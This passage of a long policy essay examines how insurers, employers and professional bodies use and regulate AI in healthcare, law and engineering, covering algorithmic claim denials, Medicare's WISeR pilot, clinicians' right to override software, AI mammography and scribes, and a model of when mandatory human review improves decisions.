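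Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it had used PxDx for years to pay claims for common, low-cost tests faster. It also said the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. A patient may still receive a bill, but Cigna is right that PxDx differs from software that ends a nursing-home stay.

Cigna's defence also makes its doctors look unnecessary. If a mismatch between two codes settles whether the insurer should pay, a clerk could sign the denial, but if the decision depends on the patient's medical history, no doctor can consider it in 1.2 seconds. State rules commonly require a doctor to decide that care was not medically necessary, and Cigna's doctors provided the required signature. The company needed no advanced technology to reduce their review to a formality.

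### Who may say no

California passed the first prominent law against such denials, SB 1120, in 2024, with the support of the state's medical association. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use AI to review requests, but in a provision aimed at forecasts like nH Predict's, the law says the AI must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about a group.

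Texas followed in 2025 with SB 815, which forbids insurers to use AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" (quoted by Pierce in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*) and lets the insurance department audit their systems. Arizona's 2025 law requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgment, without relying only on somebody else's recommendation. Of the three laws, Arizona's comes closest to describing what the reviewer must do.

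None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of denials per doctor. An insurer could comply with California's law by having software write a detailed reason for refusal and a doctor approve it in a few seconds. The Texas wording is stricter, but it doesn't settle whether a recommendation that the doctor always accepts has "partly" made the decision. Auditing how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software would be more informative than checking for their signatures.

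The state laws also don't protect many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. Since 2024, a Medicare rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and officials have said that an algorithm's prediction is not enough to end a stay.

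In June 2026 the American Medical Association's delegates adopted a policy against using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI to replace physician review of coverage. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the association also wants insurers to disclose their tools' evidence and data sources, and wants tools that review care to be audited regularly. In a 2025 AMA survey, 61% of physicians were concerned about insurers' growing use of AI for prior authorization.

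The policy would keep a physician in the decision, but that physician may work for the insurer, as Cigna's licensed doctors did. A doctor who has not examined the patient could still overrule the treating doctor who has, so the requirement protects the profession's claim to the task better than it protects the treating doctor's judgment. Doctors also lose income when insurers refuse to cover treatment, so the AMA had both a principled and a financial reason to adopt the policy.

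### Medicare pays contractors for denials

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorization before January 2026, when it began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state uses AI to help review requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and knee surgery for arthritis. A doctor may skip the request and treat the patient, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

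The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026) contrasts this with Medicare's normal arrangement, which pays regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, for each request that a company properly refuses, CMS takes the average price of the service in the region and applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed.

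If a treatment costs $2,000 and the company's share is 10%, the company earns $200 for refusing it and nothing for approving it. The digital-rights group EFF, which obtained the programme's records by suing CMS, found that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%, so a company with a low score would still earn at least $180 for the refusal.

CMS has added several safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal, and CMS audits decisions. Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company loses its payment if a refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal. It is paid at most once per patient for each service, so repeated refusals only add to its costs. These safeguards give serious protection to patients whose doctors persist but much less to patients who give up, and the Medicare Advantage figures suggest that many do.

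In Texas, the clinicians' review has clearly been much more than a formality. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that the contractor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore approved later, but this also means that many acceptable requests had to go through an extra step.

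Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes CMS letters warning four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denials. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, despite a three-day limit for a first decision. EFF's records include complaints from Ohio about patients crying in pain while they waited. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The letters do not show how many of those patients needed the treatment.

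The best data so far come from comparing health records in the six states with those elsewhere. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months patients received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) adds that use of services CMS had planned to include but postponed did not change significantly, which makes a general decline in the six states a less likely explanation. This check is fairly weak, however, because the two postponed services accounted for less than 1% of spending on the list, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*.

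The effect was largest in the first three months, when the technical problems were also worst. Ohio's contractor had told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. Part of the fall may therefore have come from doctors putting off treatment or avoiding the paperwork, and may have had little to do with AI or anyone's judgment about a patient. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says it cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

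The trial's future is uncertain. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop it.

### Doctors who work for somebody else

An employer has more ways to influence a doctor than an insurer, because it chooses the software, sets the length of appointments and can dismiss the doctor. The Physicians Advocacy Institute and the consultancy Avalere estimated that 77.6% of American physicians worked for hospitals, health systems or other corporations in January 2024. In the AMA's own survey that year, 42.2% worked in practices that physicians wholly owned. The two studies measure employment differently, but both find that most doctors no longer work in a practice owned by doctors.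 Some employers are also insurers. UnitedHealth's Optum division said in 2023 that it employed or was affiliated with about 90,000 physicians.

An old American legal doctrine prohibits the corporate practice of medicine. In states that apply it, a company that physicians do not own may not practise medicine or employ physicians to do so. The reasoning, which resembles Freidson's, is that a doctor who answers to shareholders may stop putting patients first. But many states let hospitals employ doctors, and investors often get round the rule by having a friendly doctor own the practice on paper while their management company owns the equipment, hires the staff and chooses the software.

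Two states tightened the rule in 2025. Oregon limited management companies' control over the practices they serve. California barred private equity firms and hedge funds from interfering with doctors' professional judgment, for example by deciding which tests a patient needs or how many patients a doctor must see. A program that imposed the same decisions for the owner should also count as interference, though one that only recommends them is harder to classify. In June 2026 the AMA adopted guidance against contracts that give unlicensed owners control in practice, even if a physician owns the business on paper. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* describes it as some of the AMA's most specific guidance yet on the subject.

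### What nurses report

Nurses have always worked mainly as employees, so their experience may show what employed doctors can expect. Many hospitals use software to calculate an acuity score, an estimate of how much care each patient needs, and use the scores to decide how many nurses to schedule. If a score is too low, a nurse is left with too many patients, and she still answers to the nursing board for each of them.

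National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Half said their employer used software to calculate patient acuity from electronic records. Of those, 69% said the scores differed from their own assessments, because the software left out matters such as a patient's emotional needs or a family that needed instruction.

An earlier survey by the union asked 1,042 nurses about overriding software. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, a Wall Street Journal article of June 2023, reports that 24% had received an algorithm's prompt that they thought was against the patient's interest. Of those nurses, 17% could override it themselves, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it. That 31% is about 78 nurses, or 7% of everyone surveyed.

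Both surveys come from a union that campaigns against such software, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. A difference between a nurse's assessment and a score does not show which was right. The results are good evidence that many nurses see a conflict and that some have no authority to resolve it, but they do not reliably show how often either happens nationally.

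The same article describes a case at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert warned the cancer nurse Melissa Beebe that a patient might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She thought the alert was reacting to a high white-cell count, which the patient's leukaemia explained. Hospital rules required a blood test after such an alert. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the patient did not have sepsis.

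Independent research confirms that such alerts can be inaccurate. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, on the records of 27,697 patients. The model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic disputed the analysis and later revised the model. A nurse who ignored one of the original alerts would usually have been right, but under a rule like UC Davis's she would have borne the risk of being wrong.

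### Protecting the person who overrides

Unions can bargain for a right to disagree with software. Before the recent wave of AI, the California Nurses Association had already negotiated hospital contracts under which technology should support nurses' clinical judgment and not replace it. In early 2026, nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at three hospital systems in New York City. The union said the agreements that ended the strike at Montefiore and Mount Sinai included safeguards on AI. Unlike an ethics code, a contract clause gives a nurse a grievance procedure and an arbitrator. But it covers only that employer's union members, and a general promise to respect judgment is hard to enforce unless the contract also specifies who may override which decisions.

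Senator Edward Markey's Right to Override Act, a bill in Congress, would let clinicians depart from AI recommendations without retaliation from their employers. The laws already in force mostly work indirectly. California's 2025 law restrains certain investors and the state laws on coverage restrain insurers, but neither requires a hospital to let a nurse dismiss an alert.

An older Texas law offers a better model. A nurse who believes an assignment would endanger patients can invoke "safe harbor" in writing before or during the work. Colleagues then review the dispute. The employer cannot retaliate, and the nursing board cannot punish the nurse for accepting the assignment while the review is pending. If the law clearly covered software, a nurse could record her disagreement with a staffing score before anything went wrong, and the employer would have to respond.

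### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Outside medicine, researchers have measured how often workers disagree with such a tool. Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used software to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The software uses county records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will later enter foster care. A call screener reads the score and the report, then recommends whether to investigate. The county investigates the highest-risk cases unless a supervisor approves an exception.

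Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time, the Associated Press reported in April 2022. In their study, by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022), the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families faced investigation was 9 percentage points when the workers decided and would have been 20 if the software had decided alone. The county objected that the 20-point figure was hypothetical because it had never let the software decide alone. The smaller gap also does not prove that the workers chose the right families to investigate.

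Better evidence of the workers' judgment came from a technical fault that made the software show some wrong scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The workers did not know about the fault. Their right to override was valuable here because they had the caller's account, which the software did not use.

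### Whom an ethics code binds

The American Nurses Association's 2015 code of ethics held nurses accountable for their practice even when technology failed. The Federation of State Medical Boards holds doctors responsible for their use of AI. A hospital's finance director or an insurer's product manager usually belongs to neither profession and, like most software developers, has no licence to lose. A professional code therefore cannot make an employer hire another nurse, even though it can instruct a nurse to refuse an unsafe assignment.

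A state medical board can sometimes discipline a doctor who signs an insurer's denials. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court let the state's board act against an insurer's medical director, who had refused to approve a gallbladder operation that the patient's surgeon and her own doctor recommended. The court treated the refusal as a medical decision as well as a business one. If other states took the same view, a doctor who signed thousands of denials without reading the files would risk losing their licence. But the penalty would fall on the doctor, and the insurer could hire a replacement.

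Patients also have trouble holding the insurer liable. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law bars many patients with job-based insurance from suing the insurer under state law for harm caused by a refusal to cover care. They can generally recover the denied benefit, but not damages for the injury. They can still sue the treating doctor for malpractice.

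Doctors who became employees lost some control over their work, but they can unionize and strike, whereas independent doctors who jointly boycott an insurer risk an antitrust suit.

### When the professional is wrong

Insurers and employers reply that professionals' judgment also needs a check. Doctors who earn a fee for each service have a reason to provide too many. Even Yaver (2026), a critic of WISeR, sets out this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* Skin substitutes, which are materials that cover chronic wounds, are an example. Medicare's spending on them in doctors' offices and similar settings rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, according to CMS. Changes in patients' wounds do not explain an increase that large. Doctors could buy some products at a discount and bill Medicare at a much higher price.

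Software can also detect what a busy clinician misses. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied another sepsis alert, called TREWS, at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, so the lower mortality may partly reflect better care in general from those who responded quickly. Still, habitually ignoring TREWS would probably have led to more deaths, whereas ignoring Epic's original alert would mostly have avoided needless tests.

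The reply is therefore right that a professional should not always have the last word, but it supports only checks that are more accurate or less self-interested than the professional. WISeR's contractors also have a financial stake, since they earn money when a patient goes without treatment. CMS could keep the audits and pay the contractors the same for an approval as for a refusal. The software would still catch doctors who bill for needless skin substitutes, but contractors would no longer be rewarded for refusing patients who need them.

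CMS also planned to exempt doctors from advance review from July 2026 if contractors had approved at least 90% of their requests. This would return decisions to doctors with a good record and concentrate the checks on the others. But under the present payment rules, contractors earn money when they refuse requests, and those refusals can keep a doctor below 90%.

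## When members earn money from AI

Insurers and employers use software to limit what professionals decide, but professionals also earn money from AI. If they object to AI mainly to protect their income, as Friedman's argument suggests, their objections should fade as they start to profit from it. This is hard to test because most of the AI they profit from still leaves the decision to them.

### How many members use AI

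The AMA has surveyed doctors about AI since 2023, when 38% used it in their work. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025) reports that 66% of nearly 1,200 surveyed doctors used it in 2024. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 81% of nearly 1,700 did by 2026.

These figures include very light use. In 2026 the most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39% of doctors), while 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes and only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The 81% is therefore good evidence that doctors accept AI as an assistant, but not much can be inferred from it about whether they would let AI make decisions.

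Estimates of AI use among lawyers vary widely depending on who runs the survey. The American Bar Association's technology survey found that AI use rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Clio, which sells software to law firms, reported a rise from 19% to 79% over the same period. There is less data on engineers. A 2025 survey by Bluebeam, a construction-software company, put AI use among architects, engineers and builders at 27%.

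Doctors are less comfortable when patients use AI without them. O'Reilly reports that nearly half of the doctors in the AMA's 2026 survey strongly opposed patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. Income could explain this, since a patient satisfied with the software's answer may not book an appointment. But the objection also makes sense apart from income, because a doctor can compare the answer with the patient's history and examination, which most patients cannot do reliably.

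### Selling an AI reading to patients

RadNet runs 439 American imaging centres and owns DeepHealth, a company that makes AI for reading scans. In 2023 it began offering women an AI-supported reading of their screening mammogram for a fee that insurance did not cover. Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service* reports that RadNet first charged $60 and later $40, that about 40% of women accepted, and that the service earned roughly $4 million in the first quarter of 2025. Uptake had passed 45% by that autumn, according to StatementDog's earnings call transcript, *RadNet Inc (RDNT) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Two competitors offer similar services, Rayus for $40 and SimonMed for $50.

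According to Applied Radiology's *Radiology Imaging Associates Launches AI-Powered Enhanced Breast Cancer Detection Program*, the fee at one RadNet division pays for software to read the mammogram, an additional AI-driven review of certain suspicious scans, an estimate of the patient's lifetime risk, and a telephone number for questions. A radiologist still interprets the scan, so the AI is assistive.

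*National deployment of AI-driven workflow has equitable impact in breast cancer screening*, a study of the service across four states, provides the main evidence of benefit. It compared 208,891 scans read with the new system with 370,692 read under the previous standard of care. Detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 women, while the share of women called back for more tests rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. For every 1,000 women, the new system found about one more cancer and led to about five more callbacks. At $40 each, 1,000 women would pay a total of $40,000 for about one additional cancer detected.

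That may well be worth paying, but the study leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement. When the software flagged a case as high-risk, a breast radiologist gave it an additional review. American mammograms normally get only one reader, so part of the gain may come from the second person. The researchers did not assign women at random, so other differences between the two groups could also have contributed. The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate* notes that every patient got the AI reading free during the study, so the results do not depend on which women chose to pay. Allegretto's *AI-driven workflow delivers equitable breast cancer care* reports that the lead researcher works for DeepHealth.

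Researchers who don't earn a patient fee have found similar benefits. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening, in which most scans had one human reader. AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and left radiologists with 44% fewer scans to read. In Britain, a publicly funded evaluation found that AI helped detect 10.4% more cancers and could cut workload by more than 30%, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The software's developers took part in that evaluation, and DeepHealth has since bought their company.

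So the radiologists who offer AI readings have a reasonable medical case as well as a financial one. The fee is harder to defend, because if the AI reading finds cancers that one radiologist misses, a woman who can't spare $40 gets worse screening than other patients at the same clinic. RadNet says it wants insurers to pay instead, and its *Regal Medical Group, Lakeside Community Healthcare and ADOC Medical Group* (2025) announces that three medical groups in Southern California have added the reading to their members' benefits.

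Direct income from AI is still modest. Byerly (2026), in *RadNet Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reports that RadNet's digital division had revenue of $32.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, of which $21.4 million came from outside customers. That outside income was about 3% of the company's total revenue. Most of the remaining third of the division's revenue presumably came from RadNet's own centres. Hunterbrook's *RadNet* criticises the company for presenting such internal invoices as growth, though Hunterbrook is affiliated with an investment fund that can trade on its reporting.

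RadNet may gain more from saving radiologists' time. It aims to automate the reports for more than half of its imaging volume by the third quarter of 2027. This probably means software will draft reports for radiologists to sign, and their review could easily become nominal if the company also expects them to sign faster. Its rival Radiology Partners has moved in the same direction. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* (2026) states that radiologists at its practices already produce 75% of their daily reports with AI-assisted software, which hospitals can now buy too.

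### What AI notes do to doctors' bills

An AI scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the medical note, which the doctor should correct and sign. Doctors like scribes mainly because they hate paperwork, but the measured time savings are mixed. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, one of two scribes cut note-writing time by about 10% compared with no scribe, and the other made no clear difference.

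Scribes can also raise doctors' income. American doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, depending on how long it took or how complex the medical decisions were. In 2025 Medicare paid about $89 for a level 3 visit by an existing patient and $125 for level 4. Suppose a patient comes about her blood pressure and also mentions that her diabetes medicine makes her ill. If the doctor changes both treatments but writes down only the first change, the bill may be a level too low. A scribe's record of both changes could justify the higher level. A doctor who moved one visit a day from level 3 to level 4 would earn about $8,000 more over 220 working days.

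The average effect seems to be smaller. A. Jay Holmgren and colleagues compared doctors at the University of California, San Francisco who adopted a scribe with doctors who did not. The adopters billed about 1.8 more relative value units a week, worth roughly $3,000 a year at Medicare's rates, and insurers did not reject more of their claims. Some of the gain came from seeing slightly more patients. Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported a larger gain. Its doctors' work units rose 11% after it introduced a scribe, and it recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise payments to Medicare Advantage plans. Riverside had no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the rise.

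Higher billing doesn't prove overcharging, because doctors may previously have left work they did out of their notes. To tell the difference, auditors would have to compare recordings of visits with the notes and bills. If the additional diagnoses were real and the doctor acted on them, the AI scribe corrected an underpayment. The Federation of State Medical Boards expects doctors to review what AI writes in the record, but a doctor now earns more by signing a fuller note without checking it closely.

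AI scribes suited doctors from the start, because they took over a task that doctors disliked and left doctors in charge of treatment. No large medical association opposed the scribes and then changed its mind once they raised doctors' income.

### Lawyers who lose the hours they save

Most business lawyers charge by the hour, so a tool that saves time can reduce their income. Under ABA Formal Opinion 512, they may not make up the loss by billing for the time the work would once have taken. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool that drafts a court document, the lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft. Lawyers generally may not charge a client for time spent learning to use an AI tool unless the client asked for that tool.

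Suppose a brief takes ten hours at $400 an hour, and AI reduces this to three hours, including review. The client's bill falls from $4,000 to $1,200. The lawyer can make up the difference by taking on more work from other clients, raising the hourly rate or charging a fixed fee. The ABA committee also limited fixed fees, saying that it may be unreasonable to charge the same amount when AI makes the work much faster. The Virginia State Bar's Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 is more permissive and holds that a fixed fee does not become unreasonable merely because AI shortened the work.

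The ABA's fee rule is some of the better evidence that professional ethics does more than protect members' incomes. A committee of lawyers told other lawyers to pass the savings from AI on to clients, when they could have quietly kept the money. But the committee was applying an hourly billing rule it had already explained in 1993, and dropping that rule just as the savings arrived would have looked terrible. The rule also gives lawyers who bill by the hour a reason not to adopt AI, which could leave clients paying for the hours it would have saved.

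Clients have seen little of the saving so far. In a 2025 survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel and the software company Everlaw, nearly 60% of in-house lawyers had noticed no savings from their outside firms' use of AI. Thomson Reuters and Georgetown Law estimated in their 2026 report on the American legal market that about 90% of spending still went through standard hourly billing, and that firms had raised their rates by about 7% in 2025. A firm whose lawyers need 20% fewer hours would have to raise its rates by 25% to earn as much from the same work.

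Some tasks have shrunk far more than that. Robert Couture of Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession interviewed leaders at ten of the largest American firms. One firm had cut the time an associate (a lawyer who is not yet a partner) needed to draft a response to certain complaints from 16 hours to a few minutes. None of the firms expected to employ fewer lawyers. They may be right if lower prices bring in more work, but they also have an obvious reason to say so. Garfield, the English AI law firm that charges £2 for a letter, does not depend on income from associates' hours.

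Engineering firms face a similar choice. HPAC's *ACEC Research* (2026) describes a report based on interviews with 21 people in and around the industry, conducted for the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies. The report lists the business model among the risks of AI and says that firms will compete by using AI to create value for clients, as well as to improve their own efficiency. In an earlier report in the series, covered in HPAC's *How AI Is Rebuilding Engineering from the Inside Out* (2026), the research arm's chair, Steve Lefton, says the greatest risk is that "our firms fail to harness the value created by AI". Both reports still insist on human judgment, so firm owners evidently think they can profit from AI while engineers remain responsible.

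### The radiologists' college as certifier

Professional bodies can also gain from AI. Under a 2025 agreement, OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' medical questions, can draw on the full text of the AMA's JAMA Network journals. The agreement gives the AMA a commercial partner in the use of AI that its own survey found most common.

The American College of Radiology has gone further by both setting standards for AI and offering services that help practices meet them. At its 2026 annual meeting, it approved the first practice standard for AI in imaging, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sensibly tells practices to test each tool on their own patients' scans before using it widely, record when doctors override it, watch for declining accuracy and decide in advance who may switch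 it off. It also limits use to licensed physicians and repeats the college's condition that users be able to do the work without the AI.

The standard also recommends that practices submit their results to a registry, or compare them with one, and gives the college's own Assess-AI as the example. Assess-AI compares the software's findings with the radiologist's report and shows a hospital how its results differ from the national average. It covers a dozen tasks, such as detecting bleeding in the brain and estimating breast density, according to the college's announcement on The ICE Community. Practices that follow good procedures can also earn the college's ARCH-AI designation.

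The Assess-AI registry treats the radiologist's report as the reference. If software marks a small bleed that the radiologist overlooks, the registry counts a disagreement, and someone has to review the scan to discover that the software was right. If the radiologist accepts a false alarm, the registry counts an agreement. The registry can show that a tool has started to behave differently, which is valuable, but its agreement rates cannot show whether the tool reads scans better than radiologists do. Hospitals can investigate disagreements locally but would rarely have a reason to investigate agreements. A regulator would need an independent standard, such as biopsies or the patient's later health, to judge whether AI could safely work alone.

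In December 2025 the American College of Radiology asked the FDA to let participation in registries such as Assess-AI count towards the safety monitoring that manufacturers must do after a device goes on sale. It added that the practice standard would form the basis of a future accreditation programme. Since 2012 Medicare has paid outpatient centres for advanced scans such as MRI only if an approved organisation, such as the college, has accredited them. A similar rule for AI would make a voluntary standard a condition of payment.

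None of this makes the standard wrong. Somebody has to check these tools after hospitals buy them, and radiologists know better than most people how a scan can mislead. But a college that certifies supervised AI has its own reason, besides its members' incomes, to prefer it to software that needs no radiologist.

The standard also has a conflict-of-interest rule that could be awkward for members who own AI. It says each practice should have a group that decides which tools to use, and that a tool's manufacturer should not take part when the group discusses its product. At RadNet, which runs imaging centres, the manufacturer is a subsidiary, DeepHealth. RadNet could exclude DeepHealth's staff from the discussion, but the rest of the group would still know that their employer sells the product.

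### Owners, employees and trainees

The people who profit from AI are often not the people who work with it. Shareholders of RadNet, a listed company, benefit when software reads more scans, while a salaried radiologist may just get a longer list of scans to read. Employed doctors whose pay depends on relative value units share in the gains from an AI scribe, but those on a fixed salary may only get more appointments. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 85% of doctors wanted to be consulted or directly involved when their workplace adopts AI. Practice owners already have that influence, but most doctors no longer own their practices.

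Owners also disagree with one another. The proposal to outlaw AI as a substitute for physicians came from the AMA's private-practice section, whose members are more likely than most doctors to own their practices. A small practice probably has more to lose from a company like Doctronic than to gain from AI of its own, whereas a national imaging chain can buy the company that makes the software.

Trainees have the most to lose in the long run. O'Reilly reports that 70% of doctors were very or somewhat concerned that AI would erode the skills of today's medical students and residents. According to the AMA, doctors with ten years or less in practice were particularly concerned about skill loss. When AI cuts a task from 16 hours to minutes, a law firm's partners can profit, but the associate who used to do it loses practice as well as billable hours. If juniors never learn to do the work unaided,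 fewer people will eventually meet the radiology college's condition for using AI.

### Positions before and after

| Body | Earlier position | Members' interest in AI | Latest position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | 2018–19: a person should usually be able to override AI, with few exceptions | Less paperwork; often higher billing | 2026: AI works under a physician's direction and cannot hold a physician's licence | Stricter |
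| American College of Radiology | 2020: too early for autonomous AI | AI readings, faster reports, certification | 2026: a physician who could do the work alone should use the tool | No softer |
| American Bar Association | 2023: AI should stay under human authority | Faster work, but fewer hours to bill | 2024: no reliance on AI alone for a lawyer's judgment | More specific |
| National Society of Professional Engineers | 1990: engineers must control computer-aided design they seal | Cheaper design work | 2024: the same for AI | None |

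These bodies have accepted, and in some cases promoted, AI that their members supervise, but none has moved from opposing AI that acts alone to accepting it. The AMA's position on autonomous AI became stricter while the share of doctors using AI more than doubled. State associations have taken the same position. Pierce reports that the Texas Medical Association adopted a policy in 2026 against using AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing, then asked its delegates to bring the idea to the AMA.

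The ophthalmologists' academy came closest to an exception when it backed the autonomous eye exam for people with diabetes. But it does not seem to have campaigned against the exam first, so this was not a change of mind. Individual doctors have gone further than their associations. For example, a *JAMA* article proposed licences for autonomous clinical AI.

Objections therefore don't simply fade when members profit from AI, but income could still explain which kinds of AI a profession resists. Doctors earn more when an AI scribe helps them bill or when an AI reading comes with a radiologist's interpretation. They could lose that income to software that works alone. Medicine has welcomed the first kind of AI and resisted the second, as a profession would if it cared only about money or only about human judgment.

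### Better tools or better pay

AI tools got much better between 2023 and 2026, and some doctors have surely warmed to them for that reason. O'Reilly reports that more than three-quarters of doctors in 2026 thought AI improved their ability to care for patients, up from 65% in 2023. The Swedish and British mammography results also give radiologists a reason to use AI even where no patient pays for it.

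Payment alone can spread a tool, as computer-aided detection shows. Clinics in the United States began receiving an additional Medicare payment in the early 2000s for using this older software, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms. By 2008 they used it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 626,000 digital mammograms read with and without the software and found no improvement in accuracy. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it. Clinics had adopted the software on early promise and kept using it after the evidence turned doubtful, which the payment explains better than the software's quality does.

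Researchers could test whether evidence or money better explains professionals' support for today's AI by studying cases where pay and quality change separately. If radiologists in a salaried public system accept a tool as readily as American radiologists who can charge for it, the evidence is probably persuading both groups. If support among American doctors jumps when Medicare sets a price, without a new trial, money is the more likely cause. Researchers could also check whether support falls when a profitable tool turns out to be inaccurate.

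An experiment would be cheaper. Researchers could present the mole-checking software imagined earlier to several hundred dermatologists, keeping its error rates fixed and randomly varying who owns it and whether each dermatologist's practice can inspect it and switch it off. If ownership still made a large difference when dermatologists' control over the software was the same, income would be the most plausible explanation.

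The most revealing real case would be a large physician-led imaging company asking to clear normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The company's owners would profit, its radiologists would lose work, and the college would have to decide which of its members to support.

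## Whether required human review improves decisions

A radiologist who rereads every mammogram that software has cleared will find some cancers the software missed, but will also call back some healthy women. Required human review improves decisions only if the errors it corrects outweigh the errors it introduces. That was a fairly safe assumption when the software was poor, but it needs checking as the software improves.

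### When review helps and when it hurts

Suppose an AI system gives the right answer with probability a. A reviewer looks at every answer, fixes a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share o of the right ones by overruling them. Review then corrects (1 − a)c of all cases and spoils a·o of them, so it improves accuracy only when

(1 − a)c > a·o

The numbers below are hypothetical. In this example, a reviewer fixes 40% of the AI's errors (c = 0.40) and changes 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones (o = 0.03).

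| AI's accuracy alone | Errors fixed per 100 cases | Correct answers spoiled per 100 cases | Net effect of review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 8.0 | 2.4 | +5.6 points |
| 93% | 2.8 | 2.8 | about 0 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 2.85 | −0.85 points |
| 99% | 0.4 | 2.97 | −2.57 points |

Review introduces more errors than it fixes once the system's own accuracy exceeds a = c/(c + o), or about 0.93, where c is the share of errors the reviewer fixes and o is the share of correct answers the reviewer spoils. The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. At 99% accuracy, a reviewer who still fixed 40% of the errors would have to spoil fewer than one correct answer in 250 to improve the results.

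A reviewer who approves everything changes no decisions, so c and o are both zero. This nominal review wastes time but leaves accuracy unchanged, since a reviewer can make the results worse only by intervening.

The model counts all errors equally, although missing a cancer is usually much worse than calling back a healthy woman. At 95% accuracy, review in this example would still be worthwhile if the errors it fixed were on average at least 1.43 times as harmful as the ones it introduced. The model also treats c and o as fixed, but c will be low if the software and the radiologist miss the same faint tumours, and it may fall further if reviewers relax because the software is seldom wrong. Better software could also lower o by making people more reluctant to overrule it.

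The model also leaves out accountability and the chance that a reviewer will be the first to notice that a system has stopped working properly. It assumes that each case has a right answer, which is reasonable when the question is whether a scan shows a tumour, but less so when it is whether a frail patient should have the tumour removed.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

Several experiments have measured how often doctors catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

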